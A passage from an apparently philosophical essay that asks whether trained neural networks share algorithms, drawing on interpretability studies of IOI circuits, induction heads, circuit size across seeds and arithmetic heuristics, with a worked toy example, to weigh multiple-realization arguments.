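If disabling everything that feeds the name movers cuts Mary's lead over John by 2 points, and disabling only the inhibition heads cuts it by 1.2, the score is 60 per cent. The measured scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that write the answer. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

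This is good evidence that the order of the steps persisted, but weaker evidence that each step worked in the same way. A score of 60 per cent means that other parts of the model did much of the step. The researchers also identified the heads for each role again at every checkpoint, so although the scores show that some heads always filled the roles, a new head might have filled a role by a slightly different method.

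The change of heads counts as multiple realization within a single system if we sort circuits by the positions of their heads. If we sort them by role, the circuit is the same, because one name mover has replaced another. A change of layer is slightly less trivial than a change of head number within a layer, because a head can use only what earlier parts of the network have computed. But for multiple realization in Polger and Shapiro's sense, the new head would also have to do the job in a different way, and we can't tell from the scores whether it does.

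Differences in size mattered a little more. The 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the same word, while the larger models do. Circuit size also grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.72 on IOI. Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied only one family of models and that models might agree less on harder tasks, which allow more algorithms.

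Pythia and GPT-2 small both have copy-suppression heads, which lower the scores of words that occur earlier in the text and that the model is already inclined to predict. In GPT-2 small, these heads hurt performance on IOI by lowering the score of the correct name. In Pythia they help, because both names already have high scores and the heads lower the score of the one that has occurred more often, which is the wrong one. Disabling the heads should therefore have opposite effects on the answer in the two models. The models don't share an algorithm that includes this step, though they might share the three-step outline.

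The families are less distinct than this suggests. The negative head in GPT-2 medium also lowers the score of the repeated name, so on this step GPT-2 medium is closer to Pythia than to GPT-2 small. This might partly explain why *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* reported that GPT-2 medium was unexpectedly close to the 160-million-parameter Pythia, though this is a guess.

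Hu and colleagues cite these two studies for their claim that an algorithm can outlast its components. The claim fairly describes what happened within each family, but it doesn't extend from one family to the other.

### Seed

Models that differ only in seed have the same design and training text, so we might expect them to be the easiest to match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which heads in different models might match. They might do the same thing, appear at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or have similar weights. Two models could therefore share a circuit in some of these respects but not in others.

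He tested two of them on 1-back heads, which attend to the word just before the current one. For a head and a sentence of n words, the measure is

R = (1 / (n − 1)) × (sum over words 2 to n of the attention each gives to the word before it).

If the second, third and fourth words of a four-word sentence give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of their attention to the word before them, R is the average, 0.8. Trott computed R for every head in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training.

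In nearly every model, strong 1-back attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion words. A single curve that depended only on the training step accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the strongest head's score across all the models. Larger models developed this attention earlier and reached higher peaks. The depth of the strongest heads varied much more than the timing, between seeds and especially between sizes.

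This result is more relevant to features than to algorithms. Looking back one word is useful for many purposes, so two models might both have heads that do this but use them in different procedures. Trott also measured only where heads attend, without intervening on them, and describes this evidence as necessary but not sufficient for establishing what they do.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) shows how an attention pattern can mislead. It examines how Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters process ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Both models have heads that attend from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. Disabling these heads made the models worse at telling the meanings apart, particularly the smaller one. If heads are classified by their role, both models have disambiguation heads.

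But in the test sentences the clue always came right before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous word would also look like a disambiguation head. So Rivière and Trott put extra words in between, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere", and also tried verbs instead of adjectives as clues. The heads in the smaller model were very sensitive to these changes, while several in the larger model were surprisingly robust to them. The smaller model may have relied on position while the larger one learned something more general, so heads described as having the same role may use different procedures.

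The heads were also in different layers. The two main ones in the smaller model were both in layer 3, while most candidates in the larger model were in the first few layers and some were in the last ones. The evidence across seeds is about timing, as in Trott's study. Rivière and Trott reproduced their account of how the smaller model develops in all of its seeds.

### What circuit size shows

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared networks trained from different seeds by measuring the exact circuit size in each. They replaced the activations of a set of parts with those from a second input that had a different correct answer (an interchange intervention), and recorded how often the network switched to that answer. The circuit size at a 90 per cent threshold is the number of parts in the smallest set that makes the network switch more than 90 per cent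 of the time.

Researchers first trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a string of 0s and 1s has so far contained an odd number of 1s. Each network had six hidden units, few enough to test every subset. All 30 networks got every string right, but ten had a circuit size of two, nineteen had three and one had four.

They then studied IOI in six models with the architecture of GPT-2 small. Five were trained with the same recipe and differed only in seed, and the sixth was OpenAI's original. In each model, they picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts. In the table below, 8.4 means head 4 in layer 8.

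| Model | Success of best pair | Success of best three | Size at 90% | Size at 95% | Smallest set at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

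At 90 per cent, OpenAI's model needs three heads and the other five need two. We can't attribute that difference to the seed, because OpenAI's model also had a different training recipe. The other five share a recipe but still differ from one another at 95 per cent, where two of them need a third head.

These sizes depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 90 to 91 per cent would add a head in three of the six models. In one of the five seed models, the size at 95 per cent went from two heads to three and back again during the second half of training, while the model's accuracy on the task stayed at 98.5 per cent or above. In ordinary practice, sampling error can also lead researchers to conclude that a small enough circuit exists when it doesn't, if they try every candidate set on the same prompts and report the best result. When the best set actually fell half a percentage point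 short of the threshold, this happened 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000.

Even an exact difference in size doesn't show that two networks use different algorithms. The squaring network needs one neuron for each equality check and the subtracting network needs two, but both check by subtracting. Equal size doesn't show that the algorithms are the same either, because the adding network also uses two neurons per check but checks in another way.

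Networks of different sizes spread the same information over different numbers of parts. Editing two heads will therefore change an answer in one model and often fail to in another, even if the algorithm predicts the same result for both. In the recurrent networks, the interventions also confirm that the chosen units carry the running answer. This is weak evidence that all 30 networks calculate it in the same way, because any network that reports the running answer correctly must have it somewhere in its hidden units.

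The language-model result is stronger evidence than most for the second premise of Putnam's argument, that the circuits differ. Different searches of one model can return different circuits, as with the 75 interchangeable circuits in Pythia, so two models may only appear to differ. He et al. ruled this out for pairs of heads by testing all 10,296 pairs in each model. In each of the five seed models, exactly one pair passed the 90 per cent threshold.

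Whether those five pairs are different circuits again depends on how we sort them. No two models use the same pair of numbered heads, but the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. By layer, four of the five models use one head from layer 8 and one from layer 10, and the fifth uses one from layer 8 and one from layer 9. If the layer 8 heads did the same job in every model, and the later heads also shared a job across models, the five models would be a case of strong universality, which would not support the algorithm view.

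He and colleagues applied the same method to larger and more recent models, auditing seven instruction-tuned models from three families, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads to recall a country's capital, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters need exactly three. Circuit size therefore didn't grow steadily with model size, as it tended to in Pythia, but the two studies counted different things. Tigges and colleagues counted all the parts needed to recover 80 per cent of a model's performance, whereas He and colleagues counted the fewest heads that can switch the answer at the last word. On IOI, the evidence shows only that the largest model needs between two and seven heads at the 90 per cent threshold, so its count could match or differ from almost any of the others.

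### Induction heads and architecture

The most widely reported shared mechanism in language models is the induction head. When a text contains "blue key" and later "blue" again, an induction head raises the score of "key". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined these heads by their copying behaviour because they wanted to study large models, whose weights are much harder to analyse directly. They then tried to show that the heads fit the mechanism known from small models. Reports of induction heads in many models are therefore primarily claims about what the heads do, and they leave open how the models build them.

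Small Transformers build induction heads in at least two ways. The standard one is the copying mechanism that recurred in the Pythia circuits, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why it takes two layers. When "key" follows "blue" in a text, a head in the first layer records "blue" at the position of "key", so that a head in the second layer can find "key" when "blue" appears again. Without that record, the position of "key" would share no information with the second "blue".

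*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares this mechanism, called K-composition, with another called Q-composition. In Q-composition, a duplicate-token head at the second "blue" finds the position of the first. The second-layer head then uses that position to find the next word.

K-composition and Q-composition both find the earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. But K-composition stores, with each word, the word before it, while Q-composition stores, with the current word, the place where it last occurred. Suppose a text contains "blue key", and we change the preceding word stored with "key" from "blue" to "red". A K-composition head should no longer find "key" when "blue" comes up again, while a Q-composition head should be unaffected. So the two mechanisms share an algorithm if we describe induction as a single lookup, but not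 if we include how the network does the lookup. These results come from models with two layers of attention and little else, and heads in larger models probably behave in more complicated ways.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared the 160-million-parameter Pythia, a Transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Both were trained on the same collection of text. Mamba has no attention heads. It reads a text in order and carries a running record, called its state, from one word to the next. It also has a convolution, which mixes each word with the few before it.

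They first used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the models. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activation correlated most strongly with it over a million words of text. These best correlations averaged 0.74. The average was 0.76 between Pythia and a Pythia model from another seed, and 0.81 when they retrained the autoencoders on the same Pythia model. Most of the shortfall from a perfect match therefore appears even when the model stays the same. Changing the seed lowers the average by 0.05, and changing the architecture as well lowers it by only 0.02 more.

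The models agreed to an impressive degree for such different designs, although the best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features tended to match less closely. Comparing the models' individual neurons without autoencoders showed almost no similarity. Wang and colleagues also compared Pythia with RWKV, another design, and got similar results.

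Wang and colleagues' study of induction matters more for the argument about algorithms. They replaced parts of Mamba's computation with activations from altered prompts and recorded how far the correct word's score fell. The state in layer 17 of 24 mattered most. When "key" follows "blue" in a prompt, the convolution merges the two words and writes them into the state one position after "key". The model retrieves this record when "blue" appears again. Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and Transformers implement the same induction algorithm, since both combine a word with its predecessor, store the result and retrieve it later.

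Mamba and Transformers are the most promising case of multiple realization among language models, because a running state and attention heads differ in more than how their parts are numbered. The similarity between them is also fairly detailed. Like a Transformer that uses K-composition, Mamba records each word together with the word before it. The two may therefore share more of their procedure than two Transformers do when one uses K-composition and the other uses Q-composition.

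The evidence that Mamba and the Transformer use the same algorithm is still indirect. Wang and colleagues describe their comparison of the circuits as qualitative. Their interventions show which parts of Mamba matter for induction, but they infer that the algorithm is the same by comparing the roles of those parts with the roles of heads in a Transformer. A fall in the score of "key" shows that the network used the altered information, but doesn't show that it used the information as a lookup. A more direct test would change the stored "blue" to "red" in both models and then end the text with "red". If both look up pairs of words, both should answer "key".

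The table compares the studies by what they varied and by how far they tested the claim that the algorithm was the same.

| Study | What varied | What the models shared | What differed | Was sameness of algorithm tested by intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | Size, in GPT-2 small and medium | All the components of the IOI circuit | How the negative mover heads behave | Partly: interventions in the larger model, then a comparison of roles |
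| Tigges and colleagues | Size and training time, in Pythia | The order of steps in IOI and the timing of each type of head | Which heads filled the roles, and the size of the circuits | Partly: interventions on each step, with heads identified by role |
| Trott | Seed and size, in Pythia | When 1-back attention appears | The depth of the heads, and the peak they reach | No: attention patterns only |
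| Rivière and Trott | Mainly size, in Pythia | Heads that attend to the clue and affect performance | The layers of the heads, and how well they cope with reworded sentences | No: interventions showed that the heads matter, not that they work alike |
| He and colleagues | Seed, in recurrent networks and GPT-2 small | High accuracy | How many parts carry the answer, and which ones | No: interventions located the information but did not compare algorithms |
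| Wang and colleagues | Architecture, in Pythia and Mamba | Many features, and the outline of induction | Attention heads or a running state, and where the record is stored | Partly: interventions in Mamba, then a comparison of roles |

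## What the argument loses when networks do not share a mechanism

The argument for the algorithm level starts from two networks that run the same algorithm. Universality can fail in three ways: networks may run the same algorithm with different parameters, they may run different algorithms, or a single network may use several mechanisms for what we call one task.

The argument is weakened least when networks differ only in their parameters. If two networks do modular addition with different frequencies, one description covers both as long as it leaves the frequency unspecified. The argument's premise still holds, but we need each network's frequency to predict which wrong answers score closest to the correct one.

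The premise is simply false of networks that run different algorithms, as the Clock and Pizza networks do on their discoverers' account.

### A third network for the toy task

Our first two networks for the four-input task both check each pair for equality. A third network could count the ones and test whether the count is even:

s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄
y = (1 − cos πs)/2.

One neuron adds up the inputs, and the output neuron applies a wave instead of ReLU to the total, giving 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd. As before, we read y = 0 as the answer 1. The answers are always right because a matching pair adds 0 or 2 to the total and a differing pair adds 1, so the total is odd only when one pair matches and the other doesn't.

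This network never compares x₁ with x₂. Its total s is 2 on the input 1, 1, 0, 0, where both pairs match, and also on 1, 0, 1, 0, where neither does. So no map from s, however flexible, could recover b₁, the check for whether the first pair is equal.

### From circuit to algorithm to function

We can exchange the subtracting circuit for the adding one without changing any of the 16 answers. According to the argument for the algorithm level, that is why the details of the circuit don't belong in the explanation. But we can also exchange either network for the counting network without changing any answers. By the same reasoning, the algorithm doesn't belong in the explanation either, and generality favours the input-output function, which is all that the three networks have in common.

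The function is a poor explanation of the network's behavior. Its table only repeats the 16 answers we want to explain. The table can show how a single answer fits into a pattern, but not how the input led to that output.

Someone who wants to stop at the algorithm could say that trained networks seldom learn rival algorithms, but then the case for the algorithm depends on how common its rivals are. Requiring an explanation to predict the effects of interventions inside the network does stop the regress. But an explanation of a single network can meet that requirement, so the argument no longer depends on how many networks share the algorithm.

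### Where the algorithms come apart

A better reply is that the equality networks and the counting network agree only on the tests we have run so far. They differ in at least three other respects.

The two networks differ on unfamiliar inputs. Given 2, 0, 1, 0, the subtracting network outputs 1, while the counting network outputs 0 because the total is 3.

The subtracting network and the counting network make different errors when damaged. If we set the subtracting network's units for the second pair to zero, it treats that pair as equal and is wrong on the eight inputs where the pair differs. If we set the counting network's total to zero, it always answers 1 and is wrong on the eight inputs with an odd total.

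They also respond differently to interchange interventions. Both networks output 1 for the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0. If we run the subtracting network on the first input and overwrite h₁ and h₂ with their values from the second, the first pair counts as unequal and the second as equal, so the output becomes 0. No such swap can produce a 0 in the counting network, because both inputs total 2.

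So whether the algorithm is proportionate depends on what we want to explain. It has the right amount of detail for explaining the answer to the input 2, 0, 1, 0, the pattern of errors after damage, or the result of a swap. It's too specific if we want to explain only what all three networks do on the 16 binary inputs.

One could object that the difference on unfamiliar inputs is still a difference between functions, so perhaps we only need a longer table. A table for inputs of 0, 1 and 2 would have 81 rows, and the subtracting and counting networks would disagree on 28 of them. But the 16 familiar rows don't determine the other 65, which we can work out if we know the algorithm.

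Some networks also differ internally even though their input-output tables are the same. He et al. compared a recurrent network with a chain of units that passes signals only forwards. The two have identical input-output behaviour at the delay where the output appears, so trials that only set the input and read that output could never tell them apart. When the researchers also recorded one interior unit, about 17 trials gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network.

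### A hundred seeds

We can compare predictions at the three levels using an example with invented seed counts. Suppose we train 100 networks on the 16 binary inputs and all of them answer correctly. Seventy check for equality, 50 of them by subtracting and 20 by adding, and the other 30 count. We then give each network the 65 inputs that contain at least one 2.

Three researchers try to predict the networks' answers. The first knows only the function, so she has to guess how the table continues, and she assumes the networks will keep comparing pairs. The second knows which algorithm each network runs, and the third knows each network's circuit.

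| What the researcher knows | Correct predictions on the 16 familiar inputs | Correct predictions on the 65 unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The function | 100% | 76% |
| The algorithm | 100% | 89% |
| The circuit | 100% | 100% |

The first researcher is right about all 65 answers of a subtracting network, 29 answers of an adding network and 37 answers of a counting network, which gives

(50 × 65 + 20 × 29 + 30 × 37) / (100 × 65) = 76%.

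If she had guessed instead that the networks would keep testing for an even total, she would have scored 74 per cent. Knowing the algorithm corrects every mistake about the counting networks and raises the score to 89 per cent. The remaining mistakes all concern the adding networks, which agree with the equality rule on only 29 of the new inputs but with the counting rule on 49. So on new inputs, the adding networks behave more like the counting networks than like the subtracting networks that supposedly share their algorithm.

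The researchers who looked inside the networks gained nothing on the familiar inputs. On the unfamiliar ones, both the algorithm and the circuit are worth knowing. But to get the circuit's perfect score in a large model, the third researcher would have to simulate the whole network.

The example also puts a figure on Kim's worry about projecting from some cases to others. Suppose we examine one network at random and assume that another works the same way. The chance that the two share an algorithm is

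(70 × 69 + 30 × 29) / (100 × 99) = 58%,

and the chance that they share a circuit is 37 per cent. If all 100 had run one algorithm, we could have examined one and known the algorithm of the rest. This is the main thing that the split takes away. Each of the 70 equality networks still checks for equality, but we can't infer this from the fact that it learned the task.

### Populations of trained networks

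Real training runs diverge in a similar way. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports on 100 instances of the language model BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They performed similarly on new examples like those in their training data, but on one category of examples that tested their grasp of syntax, accuracy ranged from 4 to 76 per cent.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string satisfied both of two rules or broke both. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before one has opened. Strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but aren't properly nested, appeared only in the test. All 270 models classified at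 least 99 per cent of strings of the kind used in training correctly. On the test strings, most followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule, and a small group answered according to the first symbol alone.

The last group is odd, because a model that relied on the first symbol in training would have got half the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that these models learned the first-symbol rule early and later suppressed it on familiar strings but not on others. If so, neither rule by itself is the algorithm of such a network.

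The researchers then tried to predict each model's rule from its behaviour on familiar strings. They looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where more brackets have closed than opened. Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule, as one would expect if a model's internal structure could be used to predict how it would treat new inputs.

But some of these heads made models less likely to follow the rule they predicted. Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly, which removes the pattern. Models with one type of head then followed the nesting rule less often, and models with another type followed it more often. The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average. The attention pattern was therefore a good predictor of whether a model followed the rule, but did not always cause the model to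 follow it. So predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is not enough to show that a researcher has found the variables that explain it. Li and colleagues accept this and say that their aim is prediction.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) presents a method that predicts whether a model's answer to an unfamiliar input is correct by checking whether the model computes the variables needed for the task. Li and colleagues report that features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors better than features without one. This favours explaining a network by its algorithm rather than its function, since the variables are steps between input and output.

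### Several mechanisms in one network

Researchers usually collect many examples of a task, search for one circuit and call it the model's mechanism for that task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested the assumption that a model has only one mechanism per task. They used GPT-2 small, a Llama model and a Qwen model, and wrote 32 variants of four tasks, including IOI. The variants kept the task but changed the sentence structure, subject matter or complexity, for example by naming three people instead of two.

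They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Their score is 1 when the circuit alone favours the right answer as strongly as the whole model does, and 0 when it does no better than a model with every component disabled. A circuit failed to transfer if its score on another variant was below that of the variant's own circuit by more than the noise in the test.

Each circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants. In 86 pairs only one circuit transferred, and in seven neither did. The largest drops came in a task where the model reads a list of objects in boxes and must say what one box contains. In the Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

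All nine pairs of copying variants transferred in both directions, which fits the finding that five Pythia models copy rare and common words by one mechanism. Only three of the 21 pairs of IOI variants transferred both ways, and four did not transfer at all. This is a problem for comparisons between language models, because so many of these comparisons use IOI. Two models might share a mechanism for sentences with two names but not for sentences with three, so we have to ask whether they share an algorithm on a specified set of inputs.

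A circuit can score well overall even when it combines different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues combined arithmetic with the boxes task and searched for a single circuit in the Llama model. That circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, although the arithmetic circuit alone scored −0.17 on boxes and the boxes circuit alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Nearly all the connections in the combined circuit were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

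These results show that circuits differ between variants, but not whether the algorithms do. Two circuits in one model might carry out the same steps, which would be multiple realization inside a single network and would help Putnam's side. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only overlap. The researchers estimated noise by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't capture how much the circuit would change if they repeated the search. The best evidence of separate mechanisms is the seven pairs, about 5 per cent of the total, for which transfer failed in both directions.

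### Arithmetic by many rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found no single method by which four language models do simple arithmetic. They replaced individual activations with those from other prompts to find the neurons that mattered, and about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to get most answers right. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama3-8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each adds a little to the score of the correct answer, and together they usually make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

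Of the important neurons, 91 per cent could be assigned to at least one kind of rule. Disabling all the neurons for one kind reduced accuracy more on sums to which the rule applied than on others. The average drop was only 29 per cent from a starting accuracy of 95 per cent, partly because each sum relies on several kinds of rule.

This redundancy is a problem for the third premise of the argument for the algorithm level, that changing the values of the algorithm's variables changes the answers. Changing b₁ always changes the subtracting network's answer, but changing one rule's contribution in a bag of heuristics often leaves the answer the same, because the remaining rules still favour the same number.

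All four models share an algorithm if we count the whole bag of rules as one, with steps like "apply every rule that fits, add up the scores and pick the highest". But that description is so loose that it would fit almost any classifier. To explain why the model answered 158, or why it got another sum wrong, we need to know which rules applied and how much each contributed. On average, more of the identified neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, so the errors didn't come from too few rules. The neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller on the sums it got wrong.

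Nikankin and colleagues point out that they defined the kinds of rule themselves, so the bag of rules they found may partly reflect their choice of categories. The models they studied also read a number such as 226 as a single unit, which makes it hard to add digit by digit as people do. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the field as split over whether language models add with a bag of rules or by an algorithm, such as a version of the Clock.

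Later work has found more order in the bag of heuristics. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the neurons a model uses for arithmetic problems written in symbols, in computer code and as word problems. For all four operations, the overlap between the three sets of neurons peaked and then fell as the sets got bigger. This suggests that a small group of neurons does the same work in all three formats, since the overlap should have kept growing if arithmetic relied on a large pool of general-purpose neurons.

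Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months as points on a circle, but it adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, then converts 14 to February, instead of moving six places round the circle. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in one layer. These neurons fall into groups that each track the sum's position in a repeating cycle, such as the cycle of ten that determines the last digit. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

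To test this, they took the part of the activations that carries the sum in "6 + 8 =" and inserted it into a question about months. The model then tended to answer "February". When they instead inserted the corresponding part from "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. It also gave different numbers for 3 and 15, although both correspond to March. A model that moved round a circle of twelve would not need to distinguish them.

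The experiment also located some of the model's errors. For example, the model gets "twenty months after October" wrong. On such questions, inserting its internal sum into an addition prompt produced the correct total (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of attempts. The model therefore often added correctly and made its mistake when converting the total to a month. The two-step algorithm lets us locate that mistake, which we could not do from the input-output function alone. This is a good example of an algorithm being proportionate to an error, and it comes from a single model.

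Models that represent numbers in the same way may not use the same algorithm. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that the number representations of many language models contain repeating cycles, but that models with similar representations can differ fundamentally in functional structure.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, take findings like these to describe language models in general. Several groups of mechanisms may each be enough for a task, with none of them indispensable, and a good mechanism may lose out to worse ones. In their example, a doctor must decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. The model's 95 per cent score on past cases isn't enough for her to decide, because she doesn't know which of those cases resemble this one. That depends on the disease, which is what she is asking the model about. She needs to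 know which mechanism produced this diagnosis and whether it is sound. *Management of Substrate-sensitive AI capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, a series of forum posts, goes further and treats the many ways of realizing one behaviour as a problem for causal-mechanistic explanation itself.

### Proportionate without being universal

If networks share algorithms less often than the argument assumes, its defender can still make a narrower claim: one network's algorithm can be proportionate to what that network does, however many other networks run it. For example, one of the 30 counting networks answers 0 when given 2, 0, 1, 0. The total is odd, and adding 1 to s would change the answer, while adding 2 would not. This would still be true if the other 99 networks checked for equality.

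This is the relevance argument again, and Haug supports it with another example, a sphere moving in a straight line without spinning. One set of equations describes its motion along the line and includes the fact that its spin is zero. Another set leaves spin out. Both apply to exactly the same spheres, so neither is more general, but the second explains the sphere's position better because spin doesn't affect it.

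On this view, universality is evidence that the algorithm is the right level of explanation, but doesn't make it so. Similarly, high cancer rates among smokers are evidence that smoking caused a particular patient's tumour, but smoking would have caused it even if nobody else had ever smoked.

The evidence can still be valuable. When independently trained networks have different circuits but respond alike to matching interventions, the differences between their circuits don't affect those responses. Finding the same algorithm in several networks also makes it less likely that a researcher has forced it onto them with too flexible a map, provided that the same kind of map fails on untrained networks. Evidence from 30 counting networks is a reason to be less confident about the algorithm of a network nobody has examined, but hardly a reason to doubt an equality check that somebody has already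 found and tested by intervention.

This reply succeeds in explaining a single network's behaviour, but it gives up Fodor's laws that hold across different realizers. A set of algorithms that each explain one network is closer to Kim's local reductions, except that each explanation cites an algorithm rather than a circuit.

Even for a single network, proportionality doesn't always favour the algorithm. It did in the subtracting network, where h₂ could stand in for h₁, but the squaring network has only one neuron for each pair, and on binary inputs k₁ is 1 exactly when the first pair differs. Within that network, "k₁ is 1" and "the first pair differs" are equally specific, so proportionality favours neither. The neuron looks too specific only if we also consider other ways the network could have been built. A defender of the algorithm has to say which of these alternatives count, and why they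 are relevant to explaining an answer that this network gave.
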